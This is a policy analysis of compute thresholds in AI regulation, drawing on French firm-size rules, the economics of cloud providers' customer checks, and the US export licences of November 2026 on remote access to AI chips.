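The American laws have a second threshold, at $500 million in revenue. If the fuller duties above it cost $3 million a year and a company keeps 15% of its revenue as profit, the company would earn more with revenue of $500 million than with any amount between that and $520 million. But a company that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $520 million in about three weeks, so few companies would turn away customers to stay below the threshold.

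### What happened in France

French firms take on new duties when they reach 50 employees. For example, they have to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and create a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect of these duties with tax records that cover about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates are for manufacturing firms in 2000.

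In the records, the number of firms peaks sharply at 49 employees and is far lower at 50. Firms also seem to get stuck at 49. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% stayed exactly the same size two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Firms just below 50 were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some of them would otherwise have grown.

Garicano and colleagues use this pattern to estimate a cost. The number of firms normally falls with size along a power law, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. There are more firms than expected just below 50 and fewer from there up to about 59, after which the line continues with the same slope but at a lower level. The lower level implies a continuing cost for every worker, which they estimate to be equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

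The jump in cost at the threshold was surprisingly small, at about a fifth of one worker's pay. For a firm with 50 workers, the per-worker cost adds up to 115% of one average wage, but the model also produces a negative fixed cost equal to 94% of that wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the reporting duties may have made some firms better organised. They estimate a total loss of 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages can't fall enough to offset the cost, so unemployment rises instead. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%.

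In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether the same rules also discourage invention. They matched tax records with patents from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises more slowly.

Firms near the threshold may differ from others in many ways, so a stronger test uses exports. A company that already sold cars to China, for example, benefits when Chinese demand for cars grows, but didn't cause that growth. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, perhaps because they didn't want the growth that a new product might bring.

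Using a model fitted to the whole private sector, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The 5.7% figure is much less certain than the dip itself. When they allow for statistical error in the size of the implicit tax, the middle half of the results runs from about 1% to 10.5%. The harm was limited to incremental patents, which other inventors rarely cite. A firm with a big idea expects to grow well past 50 employees anyway, so the threshold does little to discourage it.

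### How much of the French effect is real?

The main challenge to both studies is that employers themselves declare the number of workers in the tax records, as Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) point out in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. When they rebuilt firm sizes from social-security records, which list every job, the peak at 49 disappeared. They conclude that many employers understated their size and kept growing. The duty to have a works council or a profit-sharing scheme seems to have followed the declared number, and a false declaration brought no serious penalty. If so, the true costs are probably smaller than the earlier studies suggest.

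Garicano and colleagues had considered cheating but doubted that it could explain much. They also got similar results from social-security data, because their method relies mostly on there being fewer firms above 50, not on the peak. But Askenazy and colleagues found no clear drop above 50 in those data either, which casts doubt on the 3.4% figure. The export test is harder to dismiss, although it also takes firm size from the tax records, so some firms in its group of 45 to 49 were probably larger.

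The French results suggest that an AI threshold can change the behaviour of companies close to it but has less effect on ambitious projects. The loss of 3.4% of GDP or 5.7% of innovation does not carry over to AI, because the French rules add a cost for every worker a firm employs above the threshold, while most of a developer's duties don't grow with each additional FLOP. The French losses also depend on national wages and unemployment, which a few dozen AI developers can't noticeably affect.

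The French threshold remained at 50 employees for decades, so a firm could stay below it permanently. But a developer that stays below a compute threshold while its competitors' training runs grow fourfold a year soon has an outdated model, unless it can improve the model in other ways.

### Can bunching be seen in AI models?

Public data can't yet show whether thresholds change what developers build. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends before the EU's duties began, and enforcement started only in August 2026. Developers also plan large training runs months ahead, so many models released since then were probably designed before anyone knew how strict enforcement would be.

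The list is also too short to test reliably for the gap that the worked example predicts between 1.0 and 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has 31 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about four would fall in the predicted gap. Finding only two there could easily be chance.

Measurement error is a larger difficulty. Given the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates, a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP could easily be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make any cluster unrecognizable. The growth in model numbers that Kumar and Manning forecast will increase the sample size, but their paper contains no test for bunching.

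The European Commission is better placed than outside researchers to check whether models cluster just below 10²⁵ FLOP, because it can ask developers for their compute figures. It could also check at 10²³, where the incentive to stop is relatively stronger and there are many more models. But as the French case shows, a cluster in declared figures may reflect how developers report compute more than how much they use.

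### Why a fixed line drifts from its target

Legislators based thresholds on training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and capable models can do more damage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed threat to this kind of regulation, because better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Developers can therefore train more capable models each year without crossing a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

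Better algorithms do not necessarily cause more bunching, though. In the worked example, suppose a new method makes every FLOP twice as effective. The value of a run becomes a·ln(2C), which equals a·ln(2) + a·ln(C). The a·ln(2) term is the same for every size of run, so each developer still prefers the same size, and the same developers stop at the threshold, but with better models.

Techniques that replace training compute, such as distillation and fine-tuning, reduce what a developer loses by staying below a threshold. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

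Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power when the model answers queries, for instance by letting it reason for longer. Training thresholds don't count this computing power. Whether it saves money depends on how much the model is used, because training is a one-off expense and extra reasoning costs money on every query. If the extra reasoning costs a tenth of a cent per query, it comes to $100,000 over 100 million queries and $10 million over 10 billion. A small developer whose training run would be just above the threshold may find this a cheap substitute, while a company with a popular product would rather pay for the larger run and the compliance.

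### Is a rough filter good enough?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes from changes like these that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

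Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with its own interest in where the threshold falls. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, draws on the essay. The evidence about small models is sound, but it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use more compute than a larger one trained on little.

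Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the safety measures required of the developer should depend on the results. Compute suits this purpose because it is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can confirm it. Tests of a model's abilities are better evidence of risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Compute also tracks spending, so the filter leaves out developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are meant to do.

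The two sides are partly talking about different things. Hooker is right that a fixed number won't keep identifying the most dangerous models. But when small models overtake larger ones, the larger ones are mostly older. The best models of the day have still been among the largest, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out in defence of thresholds, and a threshold used as a filter only has to find those models.

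How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what a developer faces after crossing it. If crossing leads only to a notification and some paperwork costing $100,000, the notch at 10²⁵ FLOP affects runs up to 1.10 × 10²⁵, and a developer whose harmless model is caught by mistake loses little. The EU's systemic-risk tier requires much more from the start, including testing and cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler still think the Act mostly fits their proposal. That seems a little generous, although a developer can ask the Commission for an exemption.

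Hooker argues that laws don't specify clearly enough how to count FLOP, which matters for models near a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because later training usually adds about 1%. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A model with a main run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ by either method if later work added 1%. If later work added 14%, the highest share that Heim and Koessler found for a large model, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the model would cross the threshold under the recitals' method. Heim and Koessler's figures are from 2024, and the share of compute spent on later training has probably grown since.

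People who agree that the threshold will need to change may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs produce more capable models. But cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it brings companies with less money over the threshold. Heim and Koessler list both reasons and don't claim to know which should outweigh the other.

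### Adapting an existing model

In the EU, the threshold for companies that modify someone else's model is a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1%, so very few companies will be close enough to the threshold to have a reason to limit their modifications.

The exception may be companies that work with secretive developers. Freshfields explains that if a company doesn't know how much compute trained the original model and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For a model as large as Llama 3.1-405B, not knowing the total would lower the limit from about $26 million of computing to about $7 million.

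The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the model's original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that when the original developer trains its model further, the result never counts as a new model, however much compute the training uses. The developer has to update its existing documentation rather than start again, which gives it a small reason to extend a model it already has.

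EU rules give a start-up a somewhat stronger reason to adapt an existing model instead of training its own. If it trains a general-purpose model from scratch with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, it must provide the full set of basic documents the EU requires, but if it fine-tunes an existing model of that size with 1% as much compute, it doesn't have to provide any of them. Most start-ups would choose fine-tuning anyway because it costs about a hundredth as much. The rule probably changes the decision only for the few that were already close to training their own.

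Specialised models are exempt from the EU's general-purpose duties as well. For example, the Commission's guidelines don't count a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the lower threshold, as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, only play chess or only forecast the weather.

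## What do customer checks cost cloud providers and their customers?

The most detailed plan to make cloud companies check their customers is a rule the US government proposed in January 2024. The government estimated that the checks would cost each firm roughly $11,000 to $93,000 a year, while a trade association replied that a small provider could spend $1 million just to get started. Both figures are forecasts, because the proposal seems never to have become a final rule.

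### What a provider would have to do

The proposal is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The proposal's main aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and the Bureau added AI training to its scope after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The duties would apply to every US company that sells infrastructure as a service, including companies that only resell someone else's servers, and would cover free trials.

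Each provider would write a customer identification programme and follow it. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect a name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses the customer uses to access the account. For a company, it would need the same details for the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

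If the customer and all the owners are American, the provider can stop there. Otherwise it must use documents or another method to verify who they are, until it reasonably believes it knows. The programme must set out when the provider will refuse, restrict or close an account it can't verify. The provider keeps the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

Foreign resellers, which rent American servers and rent them out to others, would have to run the same checks, and the US provider would be responsible for making sure they do. The provider would have to hand over a reseller's written programme within ten days if the Bureau asks, and drop a reseller within 30 days if it knows the reseller hasn't fixed a problem. Every year it would also have to certify that its own programme is up to date and report how many foreign customers it failed to verify.

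Finally, the provider would report any foreign customer that uses its servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would state that the training run exists and give the customer's contact and payment details. The Bureau postponed the technical definition of these models, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which very few customers could reach. The identity checks had no such threshold, so a foreign student renting one small server would have to go through them too.

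### The official estimate

The Bureau didn't know how many companies it would be regulating. It identified about 25 core providers and used that number as the lower bound. For the upper bound, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most don't resell cloud services. About 99% of these resellers have fewer than 500 employees.

It then estimated how many hours each task would take and multiplied them by hourly wages, including overheads, of $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. The table shows the resulting annual cost for a firm that has to do every task, with one-off costs spread over ten years at an interest rate of 7%.

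| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and understanding the rule (one-off) | $240 | $240 |
| Writing the programme (one-off) | $1,256 | $1,256 |
| Checking new accounts | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the programme | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Annual certification | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Instructing foreign resellers (one-off) | $2,093 | $2,093 |
| Reports on resellers and training runs | $4,084 | $11,000 |
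| **Total** | **$18,168** | **$96,770** |

The Bureau's total cost for the whole industry is between $277,000 and $171.7 million a year, an average of $11,065 per firm at the low end and $93,473 at the high end. These averages are below the totals in the table because some firms already have a programme or have no foreign resellers.

The high estimate of the industry total is 620 times the low one. It covers 73 times as many firms, at 8.4 times the cost per firm. Most of the difference in cost per firm comes from two assumptions. The low estimate is based on each provider updating its programme once and opening 100 accounts a year that need checking, while the high estimate is based on three updates and 1,000 accounts.

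Each check takes 20 minutes and costs $39, so this part of the cost grows with the number of customers. The rest is mostly fixed. At the high end, about $58,000 of the $96,770 would be the same whether a provider had ten foreign customers or a thousand. That fixed cost is 0.6% of revenue for a provider with $10 million in sales and almost 3% for one with $2 million.

The Bureau considered exempting small firms but decided against it because hackers could move to the exempt providers. Instead, it would let a US reseller adopt its supplier's programme. This would save the reseller most of the work of writing its own, but writing the programme is a small part of the cost, and the reseller would still have to check its own customers. A provider could also apply for an exemption by showing that it had a good system for preventing abuse.

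The estimate covers only managers' and lawyers' time. It leaves out software, engineers, identity-checking services and secure storage, as well as what foreign resellers would spend on their own programmes. It also leaves out customers' time. If each of the 1.8 million new accounts in the high estimate took the customer an hour of finding documents and filling in forms, that would add 1.8 million hours a year. The Bureau couldn't put a figure on the benefits, so its analysis doesn't establish whether the checks are worth their cost.

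### What the industry objected to

The most detailed published objections come from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain-name companies. Most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses that would have to pay for the checks, and it asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the proposal. Its cost figures therefore need some caution, though readers can check several of its points about the proposal's drafting against its text.

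The cost is uncertain partly because the proposal defines the services it covers so broadly. It includes any service that provides computing resources on which a customer can run software that "is not predefined", and the Bureau wrote that this includes content delivery networks and proxy services. The Coalition argued that the wording could extend to blog platforms and online storage. It also thought the Bureau had counted the wrong companies. The census category that best matches the definition, which includes web hosting and data processing, has over 17,000 firms. At the Bureau's high estimate of the cost per firm, 17,000 firms would pay about $1.6 billion a year, nine times the official maximum. The Bureau could have avoided much of this uncertainty by limiting the rule to rentals of AI chips, but that wouldn't have served the rule's original purpose of catching hackers.

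The Coalition's main cost figure comes from an unnamed member, which estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The Bureau's figure for writing one is $9,440. Spread over ten years by the Bureau's method, $1 million is about $133,000 a year, or 1.3% of revenue for a provider with $10 million in sales. The member's figure is a single estimate from a company with a reason to overstate the cost. But the Bureau's figure includes no engineering, so it is certainly too low for a company that has to rebuild its sign-up process.

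The Coalition also quoted a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells customer-checking software. The banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. At $500 each, a provider with 100 new accounts a year would pay $50,000 for checks that the Bureau priced at $3,894. A bank's review usually involves much more than confirming a name and address, so the survey is a poor guide to the cost of checking a web-hosting customer. It could be a better guide for a foreign company with several layers of owners. For an AI start-up, a delay of even 31 days might matter more than the cost of the check.

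Americans would probably have to go through some checks too. A provider can't know that a customer is foreign without checking, and the Coalition said the threat of fines of up to $250,000 per violation would push cautious companies to verify everyone. The Coalition worried particularly about people under repressive governments who use American services for privacy. Providers would also have to store a great deal of personal information that hackers might steal.

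Larger companies raised some of the same concerns. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that some commenters already had security measures to prevent abuse and saw the new checks as an unnecessary burden. Commenters also predicted that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the proposal's security aim.

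None of these groups offered a measurement of how many customers would leave, but losing them could easily matter as much as the paperwork. Suppose a provider with $10 million in revenue earns 40% of it abroad and loses 5% of those foreign sales. Its revenue falls by $200,000. Its profit falls by $30,000 if it has a 15% margin and can cut its costs in proportion, but by close to $200,000 if the servers stand idle. Small customers are the most likely to leave because they can find a cheap server in almost any country.

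The proposal has made no visible progress since its comment period closed in April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in an online tracker of technology rules, still listed it as under review in April 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind both the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. The identity checks rest on an older order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the Bureau could still revive them. For Chinese customers, it has meanwhile issued an export-licence rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

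### Checking only the largest customers

If a provider with a 15% margin spends $39 checking a customer who pays $10 a month, it needs 26 months to earn the money back. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month at $3 per GPU-hour costs about $2.2 million, so even a $4,500 review would add only 0.2% to the bill.

The cost of customer checks is the economic case for a narrower scheme. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes one. It would set a threshold of computing power high enough to cover only the developers of the most advanced models, and the government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones.

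Nobody publishes a list of cloud customers by size, but the number above such a threshold can be roughly estimated. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would mean roughly 30 companies if each trained about three. If each company opened accounts with five cloud providers in the same year, the providers would have about 150 accounts to check, and the threshold would spare their other customers.

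| Cut-off | Accounts to check | Share spared, Bureau's low count (2,000 new accounts) | Share spared, high count (1.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 150 | 92.5% | 99.99% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 300 | 85% | 99.98% |

The second row starts from the same forecast, which implies that roughly 60 companies are above 10²⁵ FLOP. The low count assumes that even the largest clouds open only 100 relevant accounts a year. That is hard to believe, so the true share is probably well over 99% with either cut-off.

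A high cut-off would also spare most providers. A web host with no AI chips could never have a customer above the cut-off, so it might need no checking programme and would then avoid the fixed costs of running one. A neocloud with tens of thousands of chips would still need a programme, but only for a handful of customers who each pay it millions.

The narrow scheme does much less to stop ordinary hackers, who need very little computing power. A developer could also try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, none of which would see the total. Splitting up a single large training run is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it is easier to spread out a series of smaller experiments.

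### Can a provider tell what its customers are training?

Any duty to report training runs depends on what the provider can see. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said its members can't monitor the work on their servers and don't employ people who could recognise a dangerous AI model. They would have to rely on what customers told them, and the proposal didn't say that providers could do this.

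Heim and colleagues were more optimistic in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on using cloud providers to help enforce AI rules. They give providers four roles: keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. They argue that providers can learn the two most useful facts about a job, whether it is training and how much computing power it has used, from non-confidential information they mostly already have.

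The amount of computing power is easier to establish. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider therefore knows from the invoice alone that the customer is below 10²⁶, and would have no reason to ask until the rental had lasted 117 days. Some number formats let the chips run about twice as fast, so the provider would need a margin for error, but it wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data.

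The Coalition's objection is much stronger against the Bureau's actual wording, which depends on whether a model could assist cyberattacks, something a provider can't tell from an invoice. A rule based only on chip-hours would be cheap to follow, but it would also cover large runs with no bearing on security, such as weather models, unless the customer explained what the runs were for.

### What banks' experience suggests

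For decades, the law has required banks to check their customers, so their costs offer some evidence of how the burden varies with company size. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that complying with the main anti-money-laundering law cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses for each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% for each of the three largest.

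The GAO attributed an average of 29% of the cost to identifying customers. If the share was similar at the smallest banks, they spent about 0.6% of their expenses on the checks. For a cloud provider with $10 million in revenue and $8.5 million in expenses, the Bureau's estimates for a firm that does everything are 0.2% and 1.1%. The banks' figure falls between the two, which suggests that the Bureau's range is at least plausible for a provider of that size. Adding the $1 million set-up cost would raise the high estimate to about 2.7%, well above what the small banks spent.

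Eleven banks are too few to give a reliable average, and those banks had run their programmes for years. A cloud provider would have to set one up, so its first year would cost more. But banks also have to monitor payments and report suspicious ones, so it makes sense to compare only the cost of identifying customers.

Banks have also dropped customers who seemed risky, a practice known as de-risking. In a 2018 report, the GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Some of them may have been laundering money, so the figures don't show how many honest businesses lost their accounts.

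Cloud providers would have a similar incentive. Suppose a small foreign developer spends $13,000 a year on servers, which earns the provider about $2,000 in profit. If a mistake in checking that customer could lead to a $250,000 fine, the provider would do better to refuse the account if it thought the chance of a fine was above 0.8%. It would probably refuse start-ups in countries with poor company records before it refused a large corporation, even if the start-ups were harmless.

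Refusing a customer may do less harm in cloud computing than in banking. A business can hardly operate without a bank account, and if one bank refuses it, others are likely to do so for the same reasons. A developer refused by an American cloud provider can usually carry on by renting in another country or buying a few chips of its own. It loses time and money, and may get worse hardware if the best chips are available only from American companies.

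### When the provider is also a competitor

The largest cloud providers rent computing power to companies whose AI models compete with their own. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic and also develops Gemini, and Microsoft supplies OpenAI and also builds its own models. A duty to inspect customers' work could therefore give these providers an official reason to look at what their rivals are doing.

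The harm to customers depends on how much cloud providers have to inspect. Google would learn little from counting chip-hours that it doesn't already know from Anthropic's bills, though even those can reveal a sudden increase in usage, which may mean a new model is coming. To verify what a model can do, or whether the customer has described a run truthfully, a provider might need access to the model's design, training data or test results. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and engineers at a rival company couldn't easily forget what they had seen.

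Enforcement would create another conflict of interest. If a provider has to suspend customers whose activity looks suspicious, it has some reason to suspend a rival quickly. A developer that had to leave 10,000 H100s idle for a week while it answered questions would waste about $5 million in rent, and could lose more than that from the delay. But the provider would also lose revenue by suspending a large customer, and may own part of it, as Google and Amazon do with Anthropic, so it could just as well be too lenient. No cloud company has had to make such a decision under the 2024 proposal, and it is unclear which incentive would prevail.

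Developers that didn't trust a hyperscaler could move to a neocloud that builds no models of its own. The checks could therefore give some smaller providers an advantage, if they had enough chips and could afford the compliance staff.

Small resellers would be in a weaker position. The Coalition says they guard their customer lists closely, and it objects that the rules could force them to share those lists with the companies that own the servers. The proposal would require such sharing for training runs, because a foreign reseller would have to send its report to the US provider, which would pass it on to the government. The provider would then have the name, email address and telephone number of the reseller's largest AI customer, and could offer to rent to that customer directly at a lower price.

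## How have export licences changed the cloud market outside the United States?

The US government has tried two ways of controlling who gets AI chips abroad. In January 2025 it announced quotas for most of the world, which it never enforced. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most AI chips going to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. Within weeks, server makers had reportedly stopped shipments to Southeast Asia and banks had paused loans. It is too early to tell how much of this business is lost, how much is delayed, and how much will go to American cloud companies instead.

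### The quotas of January 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the quotas in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided the world into three tiers. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, the top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The middle tier contained every other country, so Singapore, which is allowed to buy American F-35 fighter jets, was in the same tier as Yemen, which the United States was bombing.

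BIS gave each country in the middle tier a quota, measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie, a law firm, gives each country's quota as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's quota by making an agreement with the US government.

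Small orders didn't need a licence. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that a buyer in the top or middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year under this exemption. That is about 1,700 H100s, which would cost some $45 million a year to rent at $3 an hour, so hardly any start-up or university would have needed more. But the exemption didn't apply to chips sold through distributors, and many small buyers get their hardware that way.

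Large cloud companies could instead apply to become "validated end users". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm, describes two versions of this status. A "universal" validated end user had to come from the United States or certain allied countries, and could build data centres almost anywhere with a single authorisation. A "national" one could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but needed separate approval for each country and could buy only a limited number of chips. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to be the main beneficiaries.

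### Who objected, and why it never took effect

Oracle and Nvidia publicly criticized the rule. Oracle, which had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier, said the rule would shrink the market for American companies and help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia said the rule would hold back innovation without making the United States safer. The European Commission objected because the rule put ten EU member states in the top tier and the other seventeen, including Poland, in the middle tier.

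SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting companies. It also rejected BIS's assurance that the vast majority of AI technology would be unaffected. They probably disagreed because BIS was counting orders while SIA was counting computing power. Most orders for AI chips are small and were exempt, but a few very large orders account for most of the computing power.

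Some of the critics' numbers were misleading. Steptoe, another law firm, compared a limit on one company with forecast demand from every company in the world. It set the 0.2 gigawatts that a national validated end user's chips would draw under the 2027 limit against a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI data centres would add 68 gigawatts of demand worldwide, 340 times as much. The forecast included companies in the United States, which had no quota.

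Malaysia shows how tight the quotas were. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a quota of 50,000 would draw 70 megawatts. By November 2026, Malaysia's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to its trade minister. Many of those data centres do ordinary computing, and validated companies could have exceeded the quota. Even so, a Malaysian neocloud without validation would have had to compete with every other unvalidated buyer in the country for a very small supply.

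*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the case for the tiers. Cloud companies choose sites for cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives. The countries that offer these may not be reliable partners for the United States, and each new data centre is another place from which chips can reach China. On this view, the quotas were meant to make governments and companies offer better security in return for more chips. This explains why Washington would care where data centres are built, but it doesn't justify any particular quota. Singapore and Yemen had the same quota of 50,000 chips, which suggests that BIS didn't base the figure on each country's needs or risks.

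The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect. O'Melveny reports that BIS cited industry concerns about innovation and access to foreign markets, and damage to diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. The quotas never restricted any sale, so the predictions about their economic effects remain untested.

### When renting was not an export

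Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. The customer received only the results of the calculation, and the hardware stayed where it was. BIS confirmed this position in 2014, before anyone trained large language models.

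The rentals grew large. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by a company that installs data-centre hardware, describes two of them. INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider. Those contracts, which work out to $80,000 per chip, suggest how valuable a single Chinese customer could be to a small cloud company.

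Chip sales to the same customers were already restricted. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January kept a presumption of denial for exports to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, even if the chips would stay outside China. BIS (2026) repeated in guidance on 31 May that these sales needed a licence, but added that genuine data centre operators otherwise following the rules didn't have to stop their existing operations. An operator reading that guidance could reasonably have signed a Chinese tenant in the summer of 2026, but within six months it would have needed a licence to keep that tenant.

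### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the government is still collecting comments. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

Its main provision covers data centres outside the United States that give Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Chinese" is shorthand here for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Three groups need a licence:

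- A seller needs one before shipping AI chips to a data centre that it knows will provide this much computing power to Chinese companies.
- A data centre that already has the chips needs one before it starts providing that much.
- A data centre that was doing so before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

BIS decides on applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. A data centre in Malaysia can therefore continue to rank videos for a Chinese social media company without a licence. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator would need a way to tell which its customer is doing.

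The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. This customer check applies to foreign companies that the 2024 proposal would have covered only if they resold American cloud services. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies to a covered American chip even when a foreign company has built it into its own product, so an operator can't avoid the rule by using servers built outside the United States.

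A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries unacceptably high. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. A company choosing between Malaysia and the Philippines, for example, therefore can't assume that the Philippines will remain free of the licence requirement.

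Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is meant for AI data centres unless there is evidence that it isn't, and the rule also leaves chip designers in countries subject to licensing with fewer ways to provide that evidence. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for another purpose may find it harder to get the chip made.

### How large is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Renting that many at $3 an hour each would cost around $20 million a year. If they ran all year at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and about half of what GPT-4 took to train. A Chinese start-up that rents a hundred chips is far below the limit, while a company training a leading model would exceed it many times over.

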